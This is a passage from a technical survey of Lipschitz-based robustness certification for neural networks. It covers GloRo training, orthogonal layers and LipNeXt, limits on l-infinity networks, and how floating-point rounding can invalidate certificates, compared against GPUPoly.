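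Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, studies noisy simulations and points out that an upper bound cannot be estimated unless every point has been sampled. Despite the title, the proof concerns a lower confidence bound. The method looks for the smallest λ such that some function with Lipschitz constant at most λ fits the noisy averages within a statistical tolerance. With probability at least 1 − α, the true function fits, so the result cannot exceed the true constant. Keslin proves that, under stated conditions, the probability of accepting any λ below the true constant tends to zero as the number of sampled points grows.

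Nazarov and colleagues' algorithm chooses sample points adaptively. It divides the input region into boxes and draws the next point from the box with the highest score. A box's score is the largest gradient norm found in that box so far plus a bonus, which is higher for boxes with few samples or widely varying norms. As sampling continues, the algorithm splits high-scoring boxes in half. The result is always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and converges to the true value as the number of samples tends to infinity, but it has no guaranteed accuracy after any finite number of samples.

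*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), on the stability of connected systems, offers two estimates. One is Wood and Zhang's, which is correct in the limit of infinite data. The other adds a margin to a finite-data estimate to get an overestimate with a stated confidence level. That level must depend on an assumption about the unsampled values, such as that the maxima follow the fitted distribution, because the function may be steeper in a region that was not sampled.

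### What the estimates are good for

A sampled lower bound limits how loose an upper bound can be. On one MNIST network, Nazarov and colleagues found that LipSDP's bound was 356% above their sampled value, and they describe it as very loose. But the true constant lies between the two numbers, so the bound is at most 356% too high and may be much tighter. A sampled gradient whose norm exceeds a claimed upper bound also shows that either the bound is false or the program that computed it has a bug.

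Comparisons between models are less reliable, as the bounded ReLU results show. They are more informative when the networks have the same architecture and similar training, and attacking each network is a useful check.

Sampling can also track a network's steepness during training with little compute. But Jordan and Dimakis found that the absolute errors of common estimators grew as training proceeded, so the estimated curve can have a different shape from the true one.

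## Networks trained so that a global constant is enough

The methods so far certify a fixed network. If we can choose the network, we can choose one for which an easily computed global bound is enough to give useful radii, because networks that make identical predictions can have very different certificates. For example, the function g(x) = x with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same predictions as the example network f. Both have Lipschitz constant 1, but at x = 1.5 the margin is 0.5 for f and 1 for g. Switching to g therefore doubles the certified radius from 0.5 to 1, which is the true distance to the decision boundary.

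*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) constructs a function for which a global constant is enough, given any two-class dataset in which points of different classes lie more than c apart. The function has a cone of height 1 and radius c/2 on every positive point, an inverted cone under every negative point, and the value zero elsewhere. Cones of opposite sign never overlap, so the slope is at most 2/c and every data point has a certified radius of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in l2 distance, so a global constant could certify these images up to a radius of about 2.3. But the function only memorizes the data and would probably do badly on new images.

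*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if local Lipschitz constants can certify a finite set of points for one classifier, a global constant can certify them at the same radius for some other classifier that makes the same predictions on those points. The proof does not show that training can find this other classifier.

### GloRo training

GloRo training, from the same paper, searches for such a network by adding one more class, which means "not certified". If y is the predicted class and L_yj is a Lipschitz bound for F_y − F_j, the extra logit at radius ε is

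max over j ≠ y of F_j(x) + ε · L_yj.

If F_y is larger than the extra class's score, its lead over every other class j exceeds ε · L_yj, so the prediction is certified at radius ε. Otherwise, the network predicts the extra class.

Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. The extra class is never the correct one. In the earlier three-class example, the logits are 4.1, 2.3 and 0.2 and the Lipschitz bound is 10. At ε = 0.15, the extra logit is 2.3 + 0.15 × √2 × 10 = 4.42, which lowers the probability of the first class from 84% to 39%. Multiplying every logit by 10 would also multiply the bound by 10, and the probability would fall to 4%. For the correct class to have the highest logit, gradient descent has to raise the ratio of margin to bound. It can do so by lowering the bound, because the program recomputes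 the product bound from the current weights at every step.

A GloRo network built for radius ε/2 never assigns different ordinary classes to two inputs within ε of each other. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same class as each of them.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers classified 85.7% of clean images correctly, and the product bound certified none of them at an l2 radius of 36/255. GloRo training lowered clean accuracy to 77.0% and raised certified robust accuracy to 58.4%. An attack left 69.2% of images correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy is somewhere between the last two figures. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, because the bound needs computing only once. Randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is only probabilistic, reached 64.2% but took more than ten hours. (The GloRo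 code is the certifier in which Tobler and colleagues found errors that allow false certificates.)

Leino and colleagues also measured how tight the bound was. Their CIFAR-10 network had a global product bound of 15.8, and a search for steep slopes showed that the true constant was at least 11.0. The bound is therefore at most 1.44 times too large, whereas Tsuzuku and colleagues had estimated a factor of about 40 for a classifier with ordinary training. Using 11.0 as the bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, so a better global bound could add at most six points for this network. Local bounds might still improve certified accuracy, because the steepest slopes found near the test images averaged 3.7.

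### Orthogonal layers and sorting activations

No layer of a 1-Lipschitz network can increase the distance between two inputs, so the network's product bound is 1 whatever its weights are. Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm could achieve this, but the true constant might then be far below 1. For example, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 1 and all others by 0.1 shrinks most of its input, and the margins shrink too.

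Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1. They preserve the distance between any two inputs and the length of a gradient passed back through the layer. ReLU can shorten the gradient because it zeroes the component for every inactive neuron. MaxMin only reorders its inputs and the absolute value only changes signs, so both preserve the gradient's length. If no layer has more outputs than inputs, each weight matrix can have orthonormal rows, and the Jacobian of the whole network then has orthonormal rows at almost every input. At those inputs, the difference between any two logits has a gradient of length √2. The product bound then equals the global Lipschitz constant, which is also the local constant around every input.

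The function f of the example network also has a version with sorting activations. Let p be the larger of x and 0, and sort p and 1 into a smaller number a and a larger number b. Then f(x) is the larger of a and b − 1. Each step only adds constants and sorts two numbers, so every weight matrix has norm 1. The product bound is 1, compared with 3 for the ReLU version, and the certified radius at x = 1.5 rises from 0.167 to 0.5. (The slope can still be 0 on the plateau because this version discards some of the sorted numbers.)

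Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to make weight matrices orthogonal or nearly so. The first adds a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I, which pushes each matrix W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second, parameterization, computes W from an unconstrained matrix θ by a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1. The third starts from orthogonal matrices and uses an update rule that keeps them orthogonal. Brau and colleagues tabulate ten parameterizations but do not rank them, because the best choice depends on memory, compute, architecture and target radius.

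The next table combines seven of these formulas with CIFAR-10 results collected in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). A is θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ. The last two columns give certified robust accuracy at two l2 radii.

| Name | Weight matrix or layer | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | exp(A) | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
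| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | 18M | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CPL | x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀReLU(θx + b) | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LipNeXt | orthogonal by its update rule | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

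The networks also differ in architecture and loss, so the table does not isolate the effect of the formula. In a closer comparison, seven methods used the same generated training images and had between 59 and 83 million parameters. Their certified accuracies at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, so the formula seems to matter less than the rest of the setup.

AOL has the best result at the larger radius and the worst clean accuracy. This may be due to its loss function, which subtracts an offset from the correct logit and divides all logits by a temperature. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

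### The LipNeXt block

LipNeXt uses neither convolutions nor attention. Its input is a grid of positions, each with a vector of channels, and each block does the following:

1. Add a learned number to every position, the same for all its channels.
2. Multiply the channel vector at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and another sixteenth each to the right, up and down. Values that leave the grid re-enter on the opposite side.
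4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Adding constants does not change the difference between two inputs. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of that difference, and so does the shift, which only rearranges entries. The absolute value cannot increase the length. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

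The shift replaces the convolution because a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Two inputs that each have a single 1, at different positions, and zeros elsewhere are perpendicular, so the layer must map them to perpendicular outputs. These outputs are shifted copies of the kernel. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, some shift would make only the last non-zero entry of one copy overlap the first of the other, and the copies would not be perpendicular. This argument requires a kernel that is small relative to the image, although Hu and colleagues state the result for all kernels. On a circle of three positions, for example, the kernel (−1, 2, 2)/3 also preserves distances.

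Each training step keeps R and M orthogonal by multiplying them by exp(A), which is orthogonal because A is chosen so that Aᵀ = −A. A is also small, so in two dimensions exp(A) is a rotation through a small angle. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, so for the smallest steps Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2. This approximation can stretch a vector by up to about two parts in ten million per step. The errors accumulate, so at the end of each pass through the data Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one by setting all its singular values to 1.

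Only the shift combines information from different positions before the final pooling. Without it, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%.

### ImageNet results and the loss of accuracy

In their 2026 paper on detecting attacks, Zhang and colleagues call Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing the best certified defences against l2 perturbations. For a long time, smoothing was the only one of the two with good results on ImageNet. The table shows how much Lipschitz networks have improved. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius.

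| Model | Parameters | Clean, model for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, model for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86M | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt model certifies 8 percentage points more images than LiResNet, but it has about 40 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, it leads BRONet by only half a point, although BRONet had extra training images. More parameters do help LipNeXt. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer model raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

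Adding generated images to the training set helps on small datasets. With them, a LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy, so the amount of data needed for further gains grows quickly.

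Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95% accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy on that dataset is now a few points. The loss is much larger on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters classifies roughly 76% of images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Moving to the larger radius lowers accuracy by another 16 points. Even that radius is small, since an l2 perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each entry by about two thirds of a brightness step.

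### What a small product bound rules out

Constrained networks may lose some accuracy because they cannot represent certain functions. Huster and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalized its product bound. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but increasing it further only reduced accuracy. The same happened on both the training and test images, which suggests that the network could not fit the data well enough.

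They explain this with a limit on how much a ReLU network can bend. Along a straight line through the input space, add the absolute changes in the output's slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends, and the total is at most twice the product bound if all norms are l-infinity norms. For the absolute value |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes add another 2, so the product bound must be at least 2, although the true constant is 1. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and n creases, the product bound must be at least n + 1. For the example network's function, the total is 3 + 1 = 4, so every ReLU network that computes it has an l-infinity product bound of at least 2.

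Huster and colleagues extend the limit to spectral norms by stating that the spectral norm of a matrix is never larger than its l-infinity norm. This is false for the column (1, 1), which has spectral norm √2 and l-infinity norm 1. However, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* shows that if the activations are monotonic, as ReLU is, and every layer has spectral norm at most 1, the network cannot represent any non-linear function whose gradient has l2 length 1 almost everywhere.

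Sorting activations remove this limit. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that networks with these activations can approximate every Lipschitz function if their weights are constrained in the l-infinity norm, but leaves open whether the same is true under a spectral norm constraint.

ReLU can also work if the layer is residual. In one dimension, with θ = 1 and b = 0, the CPL layer in the table computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The layer's Jacobian is I − 2θᵀSθ/‖θ‖², where S holds the gates. It is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so its norm is at most 1, whereas the sum rule for residual blocks would give a bound of 3. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. According to Brau and colleagues, the case of several outputs is still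 open.

In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) bound a whole residual block instead of each layer separately. They parameterize the block, which has several inner layers, so that it satisfies LipSDP's matrix inequality. An individual layer may then have a norm above 1 if the other layers offset it. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL layers on 121 mostly small tabular datasets.

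### Corners in the decision boundary

Even an exact Lipschitz constant does not make the certificate exact. But *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves that Lipschitz certification is complete, in the sense that for every decision boundary of a Lipschitz classifier, some function with the same boundary gives every point its true radius. For two classes, this function is the distance to the boundary, taken as negative on one side. It is 1-Lipschitz, and its margin at each point equals the true radius.

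Certification with a global Lipschitz constant is not complete for piecewise-linear networks, which include all networks with linear layers and ReLU, MaxMin or absolute-value activations. For example, a classifier that predicts the positive class when max(x₁, x₂) is above 0 has a boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. The maximum is 1-Lipschitz, and a MaxMin network computes it with a product bound of 1. At the point (1, 1), the margin and the certified radius are both 1, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance √2. The margin differs from the distance here because the points at distance 1 from the corner form an arc, while the points with margin 1 form another corner.

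In d dimensions, the certified radius near such a corner can be too small by a factor of √d. The certificate fails at radius ε everywhere inside the cube of side ε that touches the corner from the positive side. But 21% of the points in this cube are robust at that radius in two dimensions, and 99.75% are in ten dimensions.

A network with more neurons can round off its level curves. Leino generated two-dimensional data on both sides of a corner, where two hidden neurons are enough to draw an optimal boundary, but certifying nearly all the data took 200. With fewer neurons, training flattened the corner, so the limitation appeared partly as a worse fit, not only as robust points without certificates. Real classifiers may need a different amount of extra capacity, and training pushes them to round off corners only near the training data. Leino recommends smooth activation functions. LipNeXt's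 blocks are piecewise linear, but its final Euclidean norm is curved, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

### Perturbations in the l-infinity norm

The results above are for l2 perturbations. In the l-infinity norm, a layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that networks of such layers fail on very simple data, whichever 1-Lipschitz elementwise activation they use.

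One example is the logical OR of d inputs, restricted to the all-zero input and the d inputs with a single 1. These points are all at distance 1 from each other, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible. Starting from the all-zero input, switching each input to 1 in turn produces d changes in a given neuron. In the first layer, the sizes of these changes add up to at most 1, because the neuron's absolute weights add up to at most 1. The activation cannot enlarge any change, and the absolute weights of each neuron in the next layer also add up to at most 1, so the same limit holds there and in every later layer. The changes in the difference between the two logits therefore add up to at most 2, so switching some input changes this difference by at most 2/d. The prediction has to flip between the all-zero input and the point with that input switched, so the smaller of their margins is at most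 1/d. By the margin theorem, the certified radius there is at most 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for 784 pixels.

This limit does not apply to a neuron that outputs its largest input, because switching on any one of the d inputs changes the output by 1. The distance neuron, ‖x − w‖_∞ + b, is 1-Lipschitz for every w by the triangle inequality. It returns the largest input if all entries of w and the bias b equal −c and no input is below −c. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of distance neurons can represent any logical function of d inputs, while a MaxMin network needs a depth that grows in proportion to d.

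SortNet generalizes the distance neuron. Each neuron adds biases to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes their sum with weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. When ρ = 0, only the largest value has a nonzero weight, which gives the distance neuron. Training avoids sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the largest of the remaining absolute values, whose expected value equals the weighted sum.

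SortNet certified 93.40% of MNIST test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it certified 56.94% at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. Guaranteeing an l-infinity radius of 8/255 by converting an l2 certificate would require an l2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table of l2 results.

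## Rounding errors in the network and in the certifier

The certificates so far rest on theorems about real numbers, but computers run both the network and the certifier in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.0000001 just above 1, but it is 2 just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

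Rounding errors in the certifier can invalidate a certificate by making a Lipschitz bound too small or a radius too large. Rounding errors in the network can also invalidate it, because they can change the outputs so that the program in use no longer computes the function that the theorem describes. Eliminating rounding errors in the certifier solves only the first problem.

### Rounding in the certifier

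Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, began with linear classifiers, whose distance to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. They computed this radius in floating point, moved almost exactly that far towards the boundary, and tried many neighbouring floating-point inputs. For random classifiers with up to 100 input features, the success rate levelled off at about 50%. This figure relies on the computed distance moved, which rounding can make too small. The rate was about 5% when they required a proven upper bound on that distance.

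Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not work in general, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers, with inputs and biases in the billions, for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000, although the relative error was tiny because the radius was above 10¹⁶. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and using the lower limit of the result. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

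Tobler and colleagues found two ways to make the GloRo code compute a Lipschitz bound that is too small. The first uses a rounding error. They built a network with one input x and the logits t·x and −t·x, where t is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision. The difference between the logits has Lipschitz constant 2t, but the code returned 0 and therefore certified every output at every radius. This probably happened because computing a norm involves squaring the weights, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the square of such a small number to zero.

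The second is a programming error that exact arithmetic would not fix. In power iteration, the GloRo code divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹ before rescaling. Rescaling then leaves it too short, so the estimated norm is too low.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This barely affects the true Lipschitz constant. At an l2 radius of 1.58, the code then computed a certified robust accuracy of 98.42%, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

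### A certifier with exact fractions

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. Dafny compiles real numbers to exact fractions, so the only rounding is deliberate. Gram iteration, which bounds a spectral norm from above, would produce ever longer fractions, so the program cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots by Heron's method, which approaches the root from above. For the network with tiny weights, the certifier gives a bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far larger than necessary but still a valid upper bound.

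Computing the Lipschitz bounds with exact fractions is slow. It took 17 minutes for an MNIST classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds to certify. The verified program certified 46.12% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.141, only 0.30 percentage points fewer than the GloRo code.

### Rounding in the network

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. To see what can go wrong when it doesn't, suppose the example network adds 2²⁴ to f(x) and then subtracts it. This changes nothing in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the output on the plateau, where f(x) = 1, is 0. Immediately to the right of x = 2, f(x) is slightly above 1, so the sum rounds up to 2²⁴ + 2 and the output is 2.

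The output therefore jumps by 2 between neighbouring inputs that are 2⁻²² apart, a slope of more than 8 million. At x = 1.9, the output is 0 and the prediction is negative, with a margin of 0.5. A certifier that uses the exact Lipschitz constant of 1 would certify every perturbation smaller than 0.5, but at x = 2.1 the prediction is positive.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, concludes that floating-point networks are not Lipschitz functions, since the jumps that rounding causes do not shrink as two inputs approach each other. (Strictly, there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, so the largest slope between them is finite, but it is far too large to be useful.)

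The same effect occurs in ordinary networks on a much smaller scale. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel of an image by at most 10⁻⁶. No ReLU switched on or off, so the exact logits would have changed linearly, but the computed logits fluctuated irregularly. By dimming images until a complete verifier only just certified them, they found inputs that violated its certificates.

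A Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates the true radius, which leaves some slack that a complete verifier does not have. Murray tested whether this slack is enough to absorb the rounding errors, using the three classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had certified, and found that it is not always enough. A search close to the decision boundary found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, a search over images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates.

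Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of between one and four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled its effect with biases in the output layer. In the MNIST network, this made the rounding errors about a million times larger, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Lipschitz constants computed from weight norms do not depend on biases, so the exact certifier issued nearly the same certificates as before. At the standard radii, the search found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates for MNIST (0.25%), 204 for Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). More of the certificates may be false, because the search can miss counterexamples.

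### A margin that also covers rounding

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz bound of the real-arithmetic network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let M_j be the computed lead of the predicted class y over class j, and L_yj a Lipschitz bound for the exact difference between their logits. The prediction is certified at radius ε if, for every competing class j,

M_j > L_yj · ε + E_centre + E_ball.

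E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. The check needs both because the Lipschitz bound applies only to exact values. The exact lead at x is at least M_j − E_centre. Moving to another input x′ in the ball lowers the exact lead by at most L_yj · ε, and rounding at x′ lowers the computed lead by at most a further E_ball.

In the altered example network, adding 2²⁴ can cause a rounding error of about 1, so the two allowances add up to about 2. The margin at x = 1.9 is only 0.5, so the check withholds the certificate.

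For a deep network, the error bound grows from layer to layer. Let D_k bound the distance between the computed and exact outputs of layer k, and let r_k bound the length of the exact output, both over the whole ball. The input needs no rounding, so D₀ = 0 and r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, the recursion is approximately

D_k ≈ ‖W_k‖ · D_{k−1} + (n + 1) · u · ‖ |W_k| ‖ · r_{k−1} + u · ‖b_k‖,

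where u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. The first term is the earlier error, amplified by the layer. The others are new errors from the layer's own multiplications and additions. |W_k| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, because two products can cancel while their rounding errors do not. The bound r_k is ‖W_k‖ · r_{k−1} + ‖b_k‖, so a huge bias also raises the error bound in the next layer. On the three networks with altered biases, the check certifies nothing at the standard radii.

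These error bounds do not hold if a number becomes too large for the format, so the program also checks, layer by layer, that no input in the ball can cause an overflow.

The recursion assumes the worst case at every layer, so Murray also offers a tighter version for use before deployment. This version also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, where the rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller. It replaces the worst-case bound at x with the measured difference between the two runs plus a bound on the 64-bit error. It replaces the bounds r_k with the lengths of the 64-bit activations plus the most that a perturbation of size ε can add.

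### Faster norms with tracked errors

All of these bounds need spectral norms that are never too low. Murray computes them by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and keeps track of the error at each step. Let A be the current matrix, c the factor by which the program scales down AᵀA, and A′ the resulting 64-bit matrix. If δ bounds the error in A′ from the multiplication and the rounding, then

‖A‖ ≤ √( c · (‖A′‖ + δ) ).

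The program starts from an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the last matrix and applies this inequality backwards, one step at a time, until it reaches the original weight matrix. Only the large matrix products use 64-bit arithmetic, while the error bounds still use exact fractions.

This reduced the time for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds, though on a newer laptop, and the norms agree with those from the exact-fraction method to about ten digits. Part of the gain came from a simpler change, iterating on AAᵀ instead of AᵀA. The first layer's weight matrix has 512 rows and 3,072 columns, so this means multiplying 512 × 512 matrices instead of 3,072 × 3,072 ones.

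### The cost in certified accuracy

Murray measured how much the rounding allowance reduces certified robust accuracy on six ReLU networks trained with GloRo and run in 32-bit arithmetic. The HIGGS dataset contains data on particle collisions, and the two EMNIST tasks are to recognize handwritten letters and digits. The table gives the accuracies.

| Task | l2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with 64-bit measurements |
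|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

On CIFAR-10, allowing for rounding errors lowers certified robustness by 19 percentage points, or by 8.4 with measurements. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one point. Murray attributes the difference to the inputs. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while the Lipschitz term grows with ε, and CIFAR-10 has long inputs and a small ε. On average, the rounding allowance was 109% of the Lipschitz term for CIFAR-10 and 8% for EMNIST. The number of values in each input probably contributes too, since each neuron in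 the first layer adds up 3,072 products for CIFAR-10 and 784 for EMNIST.

In 64-bit arithmetic, covering the rounding cost no certificates on any of the networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, the check certified nothing.

### Comparison with GPUPoly

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. GPUPoly is part of the ERAN verification toolkit and also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray compared it with the Lipschitz check on the five image tasks. GPUPoly certifies l-infinity perturbations, so Murray divided each l2 radius by √n. The resulting l-infinity ball lies inside the l2 ball, which makes GPUPoly's task easier.

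GPUPoly's 32-bit mode also runs the analysis in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision through rounding. To separate this loss from the loss caused by accounting for the network's rounding, Murray modified GPUPoly to run the analysis in 64-bit arithmetic and allow for 32-bit rounding in each product. The modified version does not fully account for the rounding of additions, so its results favour GPUPoly and are not sound certificates for a 32-bit network. The table again gives certified robust accuracy.

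| Task | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, own 32-bit mode | Lipschitz check, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 70.06% |

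On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly is ahead when both methods ignore rounding (41.26% versus 35.95%), but far behind when both account for it. GPUPoly widens its bounds at every product, and this widening compounds as it substitutes the bounds back through the layers. The Lipschitz check subtracts a single allowance from the margin, and that allowance grows with the layers' spectral norms. The networks were trained with GloRo, which keeps these norms small, so the comparison favours the Lipschitz check.

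The Lipschitz check took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, after the norms had been computed once for each network. The modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

The two verified certifiers have different gaps. Tobler and colleagues verified the program that issues the certificates, but took a few standard facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of matrix norms. Their specification covers only ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network computes in real arithmetic.

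Murray checked the theory of floating-point certification in the proof assistant Rocq, including the error bounds, the overflow conditions and the Gram iteration. The proofs assume that a spectral norm with nine standard properties exists. The certifier is a Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has formally verified. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the Dafny program on the three networks that both were run on. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop both the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs, but testing and review are used to check that the Python code matches them.

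The theory also assumes that the network follows standard floating-point rules. TensorFlow's 32-bit mode breaks this assumption by replacing extremely small results with zero. Murray extends the error bounds to this case on paper but not in Rocq. The bounds on paper also hold for any order of additions, but the Rocq proof covers only adding the terms one after another. Neither version covers fused operations or special hardware kernels.

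A malicious network author can exploit such details. Szász and colleagues hid a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in an MNIST classifier and made the classifier's predictions depend on the neuron's output. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including DeepPoly and several versions of CROWN, missed a backdoor of this type when the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions.

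## Lipschitz certificates compared with linear bound propagation

Rounding determined the result of the comparison with GPUPoly in the last section. In exact arithmetic, neither the Lipschitz method nor linear bound propagation always gives the tighter bound. On the example network, linear bounds certify the true distance to the decision boundary, which is twice the radius that the exact Lipschitz constant certifies. On a sum of 100 ReLUs over an l2 ball, the Lipschitz bound is exact, while the linear upper bound is 5.5 times the true maximum.

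### A slope against an output range

A Lipschitz certificate bounds the slope of the score, then calculates how low the score would get if it fell at the steepest rate allowed all the way to the edge of the region. Linear bound propagation instead finds a linear function that lies below the score throughout the region and uses the minimum of that function as a lower bound on the score.

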